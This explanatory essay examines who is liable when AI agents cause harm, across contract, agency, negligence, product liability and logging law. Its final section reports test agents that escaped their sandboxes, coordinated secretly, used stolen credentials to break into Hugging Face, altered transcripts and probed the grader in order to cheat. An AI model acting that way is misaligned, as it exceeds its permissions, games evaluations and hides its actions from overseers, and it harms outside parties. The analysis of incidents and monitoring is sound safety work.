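Contract law also determines whether a company must honour what its agent promises, for example if the email had offered the recipient a 40% discount. Courts have long treated the output of automatic systems as the act of the business that uses them. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024) cites State Farm v. Bockhorst, a 1972 US case in which an insurer had to honour a policy renewal that its computer had made. The judges reasoned that a computer does only what its programmers direct, so people are at fault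 for its errors. That reasoning fits a language model badly, because no programmer directed it to offer the discount. Holding the company to the offer still seems right, since the recipient saw an offer in the company's name and the company chose to let software write its offers.

Companies also use contracts to divide the cost among themselves. A deployer can require its vendor to reimburse it for harm from unauthorised actions, and a vendor can disclaim liability or make human approval a condition of use. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that these terms do not bind consumers or regulators. A customer can therefore sue the deployer regardless of the deployer's contract with the vendor.

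### Principal and agent, by analogy

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, the principal agrees that the agent will act for it and under its control, and the agent consents. Software can't consent, so courts can apply these rules to AI agents only by analogy. Frankfurt Kurnit expects three of them to matter:

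- Actual authority exists if the principal has told the agent that it may act, through instructions or settings, or has repeatedly let it do such tasks. The employee's request gave the agent authority to write to the recipient, but probably not to disclose another customer's address.
- Apparent authority exists if the principal's conduct gives an outsider good reason to believe that the agent may act. An agent that writes from the company's own email account probably has it.
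- Ratification occurs if the principal knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act. A company that discovered the unauthorised discount and kept the resulting order would have ratified the offer.

These rules work best for promises. For accidents, the closer comparison is with employers, who usually pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. But the employee must normally have done something legally wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. A court could get around this by asking whether a human employee who sent the same email would have been negligent. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, favours legally treating AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace people with software to escape liability for mistakes.

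A vendor can also be an agent in the legal sense. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screened them for employers, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Treating the vendor rather than its software as the agent avoids the problem of consent, but the ruling did not decide whether Workday was liable.

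### Negligence

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her a loss that the law compensates. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a British Columbia tribunal applied a version of this test to a company's chatbot. The chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. Another page on the site contradicted this, and the airline refused him the discount.

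Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. The tribunal found for him on every point. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

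Sookman regrets that the decision explains so little about why the airline was negligent. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, though it might have argued that it had tested the software carefully. It also didn't appear to rely on any terms disclaiming liability, and the chatbot reportedly did not use AI. The decision is therefore weak authority on how much care a company must take with a language model, but the tribunal did reject the "separate entity" argument.

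In the email case, the customer's best argument is against the deployer, for giving the agent more files than the task required or for relying on an approver who had to review 200 requests an hour. A claim against the developer would require evidence such as an internal test that revealed the problem before release. She could plausibly sue the tool maker if its tool returned the wrong customer's record, or the employee if the instructions invited the disclosure. Any negligence claim would also be harder to win because many legal systems restrict such claims for distress or purely financial loss.

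### What California's AB 316 bars and what it leaves open

California bars the "separate entity" argument by statute. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

The section creates no new claim, so the customer still has to prove every element of negligence or whatever other claim she brings. It also expressly preserves any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity was at fault. In the email case, the line would probably fall as follows:

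| The company's argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The agent reworded the email on its own, so the company is not liable | Barred |
| The recipient already knew the address, so the email caused no loss | Open, as evidence about causation |
| No test or earlier incident suggested that the agent would evade a check | Open, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The database tool returned a file that the agent had not requested | Open, as evidence of the tool maker's fault |
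| The company took reasonable care | Open, because the customer must prove negligence |

The argument that the disclosure was unforeseeable relies on much the same facts as the barred argument that the agent acted independently. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, fearing it would exclude all evidence about what the AI system did, and the Senate amended it in September 2025 to clarify the point. The company can therefore describe the agent's unexpected behaviour to show that nobody could have foreseen the disclosure, but it can't argue that nobody is liable because the agent acted independently. A jury presumably couldn't assign 30% of the fault to the agent and reduce the damages accordingly, since the statute refers to the fault of a "person or entity".

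The California Senate Rules Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), found no case in which the defence barred by the bill had succeeded. Its example of a failed attempt is Air Canada's, which cost the airline $812.02 in damages and fees. The statute therefore changes little for now, though it may save plaintiffs from having to argue the point. Srinivasan (2026) objects that the statute assumes a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, and wants lawmakers to require traceability before harms force courts to improvise. The statute doesn't help a victim who cannot identify any of the three, because it only restricts what those parties can argue in court.

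### The German ruling on Google's AI summaries

The Munich regional court reached a similar result on 28 May 2026 by treating AI-generated text as Google's own statement (LG München I, 2026). A publisher and a related company had sued over Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the publisher's name. The summary then described the publisher as known for dubious practices and linked it to companies with which it had no connection.

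German law distinguishes two kinds of liability here. A search engine that only links to other people's pages is an indirect interferer, and it must act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. A direct interferer has caused the violation by its own conduct. Google argued that it belonged in the first category, but the court put it in the second, for these reasons:

1. The summary organised and evaluated the material in its own words, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.
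2. Google had introduced the AI system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.
3. Google could have compared the summary with the pages on which it was based.
4. People need search engines to use the internet, but they can manage without AI summaries.
5. If Google were not liable, the publisher might have no one to sue, since the other websites never made the false claims.

Google also argued that users know they should not trust AI text blindly. The court replied that a reader's ability to check a statement does not free its maker from liability.

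The German ruling against Google is narrower than the conclusion in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) that every business using generative AI to communicate with the public is now answerable for the output. The ruling is an interim injunction from a court of first instance, and Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports that Google will appeal. It orders Google to stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation, and awards no damages. Such an injunction doesn't require fault, whereas damages often do. The court also considered that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but did not have to decide this because the publisher had complained twice.

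Other German courts are moving in the same direction. According to Vetrugno, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a claim a chatbot had made up, and courts in Frankfurt and Hamm relied on competition law. The Hamm case may go to the Federal Court of Justice.

The Munich court's reasoning would be harder to apply to the email. Google both offered the summaries and controlled the algorithms, but the company in the example uses another company's model. A court that emphasised the deployer's choice to let the agent write in its name would hold the deployer liable, while one that emphasised the developer's control over how the model works might hold the developer liable.

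### Product liability

In the United States, a plaintiff can argue that an agent's design was defective, for example because it did not require approval for high-stakes actions, or that the vendor failed to warn of known risks. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, courts will probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. They may first have to decide whether an agent is a product, because product liability law developed around physical goods.

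The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, includes software in its definition of a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while rules from 1985 continue to cover earlier ones. The recitals (the explanatory statements before the articles) extend it to AI systems and to software that runs in the cloud.

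Under the directive, the claimant must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under its recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. This removes much of the responsibility gap that Matthias described, for the losses the directive covers.

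Several parties in the email case could count as manufacturers:

- The agent's builder is the manufacturer of the finished product.
- The deployer is also a manufacturer if it built the agent for its own use. It can become one by substantially modifying someone else's agent and putting it into service.
- The model developer and the tool maker supply components. Each is liable if its component was defective and made the whole product defective, provided that the manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration.

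An employee who only uses the agent is not a manufacturer. If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and no contract can remove that right. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from software or updates still under their control. They can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. This argument would be hard to make about disclosures of private data, which developers already know to be a risk.

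The directive would not help the customer in the email case, because it compensates only certain losses, and only those of natural persons. Its effect on some variations of the case would probably be as follows:

| What the agent did | Whether the directive covers the loss |
|---|---|
| Disclosed a customer's address | No, because an infringement of privacy is not enough by itself |
| Disclosed the address to a violent former partner, who injured her | Possibly, as personal injury, if she can establish a defect and causation |
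| Deleted a family's photographs | Yes, for the resulting financial loss, unless the family can restore them at no cost |
| Deleted a company's customer database | No, because the data served professional purposes |
| Paid the wrong supplier | No, because this is a purely economic loss |

People can still seek compensation under other laws, and a data-protection claim would be the obvious one for the disclosed address. But many deployed agents mainly handle messages, money and business records, so much of the harm they are likely to cause falls outside the EU's new rules on defective products.

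### How a missing log can shift the burden of proof

A claimant normally bears the burden of proof, so she loses if the evidence is missing. If nobody can tell from the log whether the agent deleted a file, an ordinary negligence claim over the file may fail, and the company that deployed the agent benefits from its own poor records. US federal courts can instruct a jury to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. A company that never recorded the evidence is unlikely to meet that condition.

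The EU directive is more favourable to claimants. Suppose a family asks a commercial agent to tidy a folder, and their photographs disappear a minute later. The family sues the agent's manufacturer, and the case proceeds as follows:

1. The family presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the request and the time of the loss.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
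3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
4. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the loss, if the loss is typical of such a defect. The directive does not spell out whether a defect that the court has merely presumed is enough for this step.
5. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, but the best evidence for doing so would usually be a log.

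Whether the presumption of a defect applies depends on why the log is missing. It clearly applies if the manufacturer has the log and withholds it. If the log was only ever on another company's servers, it may not be "at the defendant's disposal", and a manufacturer that never recorded anything has nothing to disclose.

The family then has two other options. First, the court must presume a defect, causation or both if the family would find them excessively difficult to prove, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely. This requires some evidence, but less than full proof. Second, the court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk of the damage the family suffered. A legal duty to keep logs might qualify, although the manufacturer could argue that logs explain accidents but do not prevent them.

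A manufacturer that keeps no log may therefore be better off at the third step than one that hides a bad log. But keeping no log is a considerable risk, because the manufacturer may face a presumption it cannot rebut.

### Computer-misuse law and intent

Laws against hacking are a poor fit for accidents. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an agent acting on its own, according to legal experts interviewed by Bloomberg (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Intent is barely at issue in the email case, because the agent had permission to use the database and the mail system.

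The case would be harder if the outside service had refused the agent's query and the agent had then logged in with a password it found in a file. A person who did this deliberately could be guilty of a crime. But the employee wanted only an email, the company did not know the password was there, and the developer did not know about the task. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warns that existing law could leave nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

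Weil's warning applies most clearly to offences that require intent. The service could still sue the company for negligence if the company had left passwords where the agent could read them. An employee who told the agent to get the record by any means might have the necessary intent, as might a manager who learned of the first break-in and let the agent continue. To prove intent, the service would need the employee's instructions and evidence of what the manager knew. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court treated the shopping agent as the customer's tool, which suggests that users may be the more likely defendants when an agent does what they asked.

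### The email case under each route

For the original email, the customer's prospects under these routes look roughly like this:

| Route | Deployer | Model developer | Tool maker | User (the employee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Good, if it promised confidentiality | None without a contract | None without a contract | None without a contract |
| Agency, by analogy | Fair, if a court compares the agent to an employee | Weak, unless it performed the task on the deployer's behalf | Weak, for the same reason | Weak, because the employee acted for the company |
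| Negligence | Good, if it gave the agent needless access or relied on a poor check | Fair, if it ignored a known fault | Fair, if the tool returned the wrong record | Possible, if the instructions were careless |
| EU product liability | None for loss of privacy alone | None for loss of privacy alone | None for loss of privacy alone | None |
| Computer misuse | None, because the access was authorised | None | None | None |

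The deployer is the most exposed to liability, partly because only it made promises to the customer. To recover some of the cost from a supplier, it would need evidence of which component failed, so it has its own reasons to keep a good log.

### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

The EU AI Act regulates companies directly, whether or not anyone sues. Its duties on logs concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. As adopted in 2024, the Act has four relevant parts:

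- Article 12 requires these systems to be capable of recording events automatically.
- Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put such systems on the market or into use under their own names, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, who must also inform the provider if they identify a serious incident.
- Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. The general limit is 15 days after they learn of the incident, with a limit of ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

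A serious incident is one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that systems already in use by the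 relevant date can be exempt from the full requirements until their design changes significantly.

The postponement may not formally cover Article 73, which is in a different chapter from the duties on logs. But Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, so it probably has little effect before the new dates. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

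An agent that answers customers' emails is probably not high-risk, so the Act would not require logs of what it does. Even for high-risk systems, the Act requires providers to keep logs for only six months, while a person injured by a defective product has three years to sue, counted from when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was liable. A provider could therefore lawfully delete the log before she makes a claim, unless another law required it to keep the log longer. The Act also gives victims no compensation. The Munich court noted that the Act only lets them complain to an authority, in addition to any remedies they already have.

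In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. Stanciuc reports that the message came after Anthropic revealed that its models had given police a false tip during a test. The group said it would not tolerate late notification, but its warning is not a statute that defines incidents and sets deadlines.

### Who should pay

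The simplest proposal is to make the deployer pay first. It chose the task and the permissions, profits from the agent, and is usually the easiest party for a victim to find. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Promise Theory, which models cooperation between independent actors. Each actor in a chain can refuse what the previous one supplies, so responsibility moves downstream, towards the agent's owner and finally its user. The argument works only if the downstream party could realistically have refused or checked what it was given. A small business can refuse to buy an agent, but it can't inspect the model and may learn of a fault only after a customer complains.

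Holding the developer liable puts the cost on the company best able to correct the model. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that the remaining gaps in liability mostly concern model developers. The think tank interface suggests a parallel with the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is sufficiently autonomous. A Lawfare analysis argues, however, that users should bear more responsibility the better they understand the risks. If developers always paid, they might withhold imperfect tools that are useful to people who understand those risks. Developers also can't prevent a company that deploys a sound model from giving it access to every customer's file.

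A reasonable compromise would let the victim claim full damages from the deployer, which could then recover a share from the developer or tool maker. The victim would not have to work out which component failed. The companies hold the evidence and would have to settle that among themselves. If the deployer were insolvent, the victim would need a direct claim against the developer or tool maker.

There is a separate dispute about whether companies should pay when they took reasonable care. Under a test that the US judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, failing to take a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

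B < p × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, p is the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the loss. If one email in 10,000 discloses private data, the average loss is $5,000, and a careful human review costs $2 per email, then the expected harm is 0.0001 × $5,000 = $0.50 per email. That is less than the cost of the review, so skipping it is not negligent. Over a million emails, about 100 customers would lose a total of $500,000 and receive no compensation.

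Under strict liability, the company would pay the $500,000. It still would not review every email, because that would cost $2 million, but it would have to count the losses when deciding how much work to give the agent. Customers also would not have to prove what a reasonable company would have done, which is difficult when practices are new. The EU directive's recitals describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

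The case against strict liability is that an agent's benefits often go to people who don't pay its maker, so a maker that bears all the costs may offer too little of a useful service. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI largely fits traditional tort law. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch wants targeted refinements to that law and thinks AI raises distinctive problems only when systems are complex or benefit third parties.

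The number of errors can also make liability very expensive. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of Google's AI summaries. If every search produced a summary, that rate would mean 16,000 wrong summaries a second, though most would harm nobody. The Munich court noted that Google had not shown that liability would make AI in search impossible, and Schneier thinks it would be good if Google had to make such errors extremely rare.

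Insurance could make strict liability bearable by turning a rare large loss into a regular premium. It would also protect victims if the deployer became insolvent, and an insurer could demand good logs before offering cover. But insurers need data on past losses to set prices, and agents are new. One faulty model could also cause thousands of claims on the same day, which is harder to insure than independent accidents. And a fully insured company has less reason to be careful unless its premium depends on its record.

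The Trump administration wants to use lawsuits in place of much AI regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators liable for what they build. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules. The advantages of this approach are that legislators don't have to predict every way an agent might fail, and that developers, who know their own systems best, can choose how to make them safer.

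Liability's deterrent effect also depends on victims being able to win in court, which can be hard. The hacking statute requires intent, negligence requires proof of carelessness, and few people will hire a lawyer because an agent disclosed their address. Lawsuits also deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. A firm worth $10 million has little more to fear from causing a loss of $1 billion than from causing one of $10 million. For harms that no one could compensate or reverse, a rule that applies before deployment works better than liability.

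Two proposals in Congress would strengthen the lawsuits on which the administration relies. Stanciuc reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers to be liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This would help victims when no one intended a break-in, but they would still have to show what limits were reasonable. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would go further by making developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Opponents can object that developers would then pay for risks that deployers created, while supporters can argue that relying on liability makes little sense if developers are rarely liable.

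The law also has to deal with cases where there is nobody to sue. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard that draws on medieval English animal law. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held responsible for them. The owner of a low-risk system, such as a city's information chatbot, would correct its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms, as the owner of a small dog would. Dangerous systems with owners would need closer regulation. Society would mostly tolerate harmless systems without owners, as it did foxes. The proposal compares dangerous systems without owners to wolves, which people tried to eliminate.

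The comparison with dogs usefully separates the size of the risk from who can pay, but an agent can change category more easily than a dog. The same downloaded model might run a harmless chatbot for one person and attack computers for another. A victim of the attack would need compensation from somewhere else. The EU directive lets member states use existing compensation schemes or create new ones, preferably funded without public money, for people injured by defective products when no liable company exists or the liable companies cannot pay.

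## A worked case: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had not been deployed to customers, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure how well its models could hack. The same concepts still apply because the harm fell on an outside company that had no part in the testing. Like the recipient of the disclosed email, Hugging Face had to find out what had happened and whose agents had done it.

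The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and each other.

### What each company knew, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the whole attack, and that the company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not know which language model the agents used. It had reported the incident to law enforcement agencies but could not tell them who was behind it.

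Hugging Face first tried to read its logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used a downloadable model on its own machines.

By 28 July, Hugging Face had also published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which the software developer Willison (2026) described as extremely detailed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside computer they used as a base, and matched them with its own platform's logs. It had recovered the agents' logs, partly by luck, while stopping the attack. With only its own logs, it would have seen only what reached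 its systems.

OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's public announcement. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert about agents in its own research systems led OpenAI to investigate. At first, nothing connected the agents' activity to Hugging Face.

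OpenAI's staff connected the attack to their agents on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server name alone would have been weak evidence, since OpenAI could have been another victim, but the three matches together were hard to explain unless OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

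Neither company could have identified the agents from its own records alone. An agent identifier would have done little to help, because agents breaking into a system have no reason to show one.

OpenAI had received several earlier warnings about its agents:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and getting forbidden internet access | Did not pass the significance of this on to the leaders who handled the July outage |
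| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | Stopped the ExploitGym runs and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

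Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the July outage, OpenAI believed it had solved the problem. But the agents had a new message board by 8 July.

Judging by the entries for 27 June and 5 July, somebody at OpenAI knew each important fact, but the people deciding whether to restart the evaluation apparently did not know all of them. Responders had already identified the message board in June, yet OpenAI says that the board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for the July response.

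### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine how its agents had behaved. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and agreed to answer seven questions:

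1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their main actions, in order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. How did they collaborate?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.

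The researchers relied mostly on a copy of the agents' main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They could ask for more data but could not take it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

At first the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Because that search selected agents that took part, the sample was useful for reconstructing the attack but poorly suited to learning how many agents declined to join. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board.

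The researchers also used the message board as a second list of actions to estimate how much was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one, and concluded that they had transcripts for slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of several percentage points, but the estimate is still much better than an assurance that the data are complete.

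Wijk and colleagues could not read everything, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, but they made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

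GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it could have deliberately misled them without their noticing. They found no case of this, and the model accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack. A second analysis by a model from another company would still have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to share the transcripts.

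### What happened

About 1,200 agents communicated on the message board, although they were supposed to work separately, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, though with fewer safeguards than customers get.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test or a related one. It found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

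Establishing why the agents did it took longer. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions to the test, and OpenAI's first statement gave the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked. Many already had a way to obtain their flags by cheating, but believed the grader would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

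Stealing solutions was a reasonable guess from the actions alone. The correction depended on the agents' messages and written reasoning, which only OpenAI could provide. It is also less certain than the sequence of events because it relies more on summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol.

The record has other gaps. Most transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity, and some end early. Individual actions have no timestamps, so the researchers had to estimate when each one happened. Some agents also communicated through other channels, although these probably carried a small share of the messages.

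Agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only small and obvious alterations, but could not rule out subtler ones. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, none of the attempts the company observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the researchers received a different copy of the record from the one the graders use. Otherwise they conflict, and OpenAI ought to explain the difference.

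None of this casts much doubt on the main events. Hugging Face's logs, the message board and the transcripts came from different systems, and two companies with different interests agree on what happened at Hugging Face. There is less independent evidence about events inside OpenAI. The security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings, but OpenAI's side had hired it. On the day the reports appeared, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

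### Whether the agents complied

The answer depends on the rule:

| Rule | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the specified weakness to solve the task | The agents' instructions, transcripts and messages | Violated |
| Do not enter Hugging Face's private systems without permission | Logs from both companies | Violated |
| Do not communicate with agents working on other tasks | OpenAI's intention to isolate the agents | Violated only if OpenAI had told the agents this |
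| OpenAI's staff must follow its procedures for incidents | OpenAI's short account of its response to each warning | Undecidable from what OpenAI has published |

The third rule is less clear than it looks. OpenAI built an environment meant to keep the agents apart, but a barrier is not the same as an instruction not to collaborate. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents in some settings. An agent that found messages from other agents might have thought collaboration was acceptable, at least until the messages proposed attacking another company.

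The agents' reasoning makes it much less plausible that they attacked Hugging Face because of a misunderstanding. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined because they wanted to help their peers and thought the research would be useful. One agent quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called using a leaked credential against an outside company "arguably unauthorized".

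If an agent writes that its action is unauthorised and then continues, that is good evidence that it had the relevant information, but not that it was conscious of doing wrong.

In another example, an agent stopped because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. A second agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. No person had authorised anything. Tracing the first agent's permission back through the delegation chain would lead to another agent with no authority over Hugging Face's systems.

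Some agents refused. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." But refusals seem to have been uncommon at the height of the attack, when more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in.

Recognising a boundary did not make the agents respect it, but their instructions and surrounding software apparently had a large effect on whether they did. OpenAI later tested how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

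### Who was responsible

The agents caused the intrusion, in the sense that they chose and carried out the steps without a person directing them. Four other causes involve decisions by people, most of them at OpenAI.

**The evaluation.** ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks may be impossible to solve as intended. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

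(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks, but the hardest tasks are the most likely to show that a new model is more capable than its predecessors. It would have been easier to let agents report that a task was impossible and reward them for stopping, which OpenAI says it is now training models to do. OpenAI had also allowed some agents to do an extremely large amount of reasoning, and agents that reasoned more were more likely to end up on the message board.

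**Training.** OpenAI found that cheating and probing for weaknesses became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded such behaviour. The model also trained while agents had access to the first message board. If OpenAI had stopped that activity in May, the model might have been less inclined to build another board in July. This is plausible but depends on OpenAI's own analysis, because the outside researchers did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

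Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the technical report shows that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI admits that it should have responded earlier to some of the early signals. It also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate in hindsight, after tuning at least some of its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

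**Infrastructure.** Many of the agents' environments shared one credential for the internal service that held the message board. The service, made by the software company JFrog, had previously unknown flaws. Hugging Face's systems also had weaknesses, and some of its users had left credentials exposed on the internet. All of these were probably necessary for the attack to succeed as it did. That alone does not put Hugging Face or JFrog at fault, because Hugging Face did not agree to have its defences tested and JFrog could not have fixed flaws it did not know about.

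Most of the responsibility seems to belong to OpenAI. It trained the models, received the warnings, ran the evaluation and had the authority to stop it. Matthias's argument that nobody can justly be held responsible for what a learning machine does is weak here, at least after 5 July. By then OpenAI knew that agents in the same evaluation had taken control of one of its internal services, although it could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

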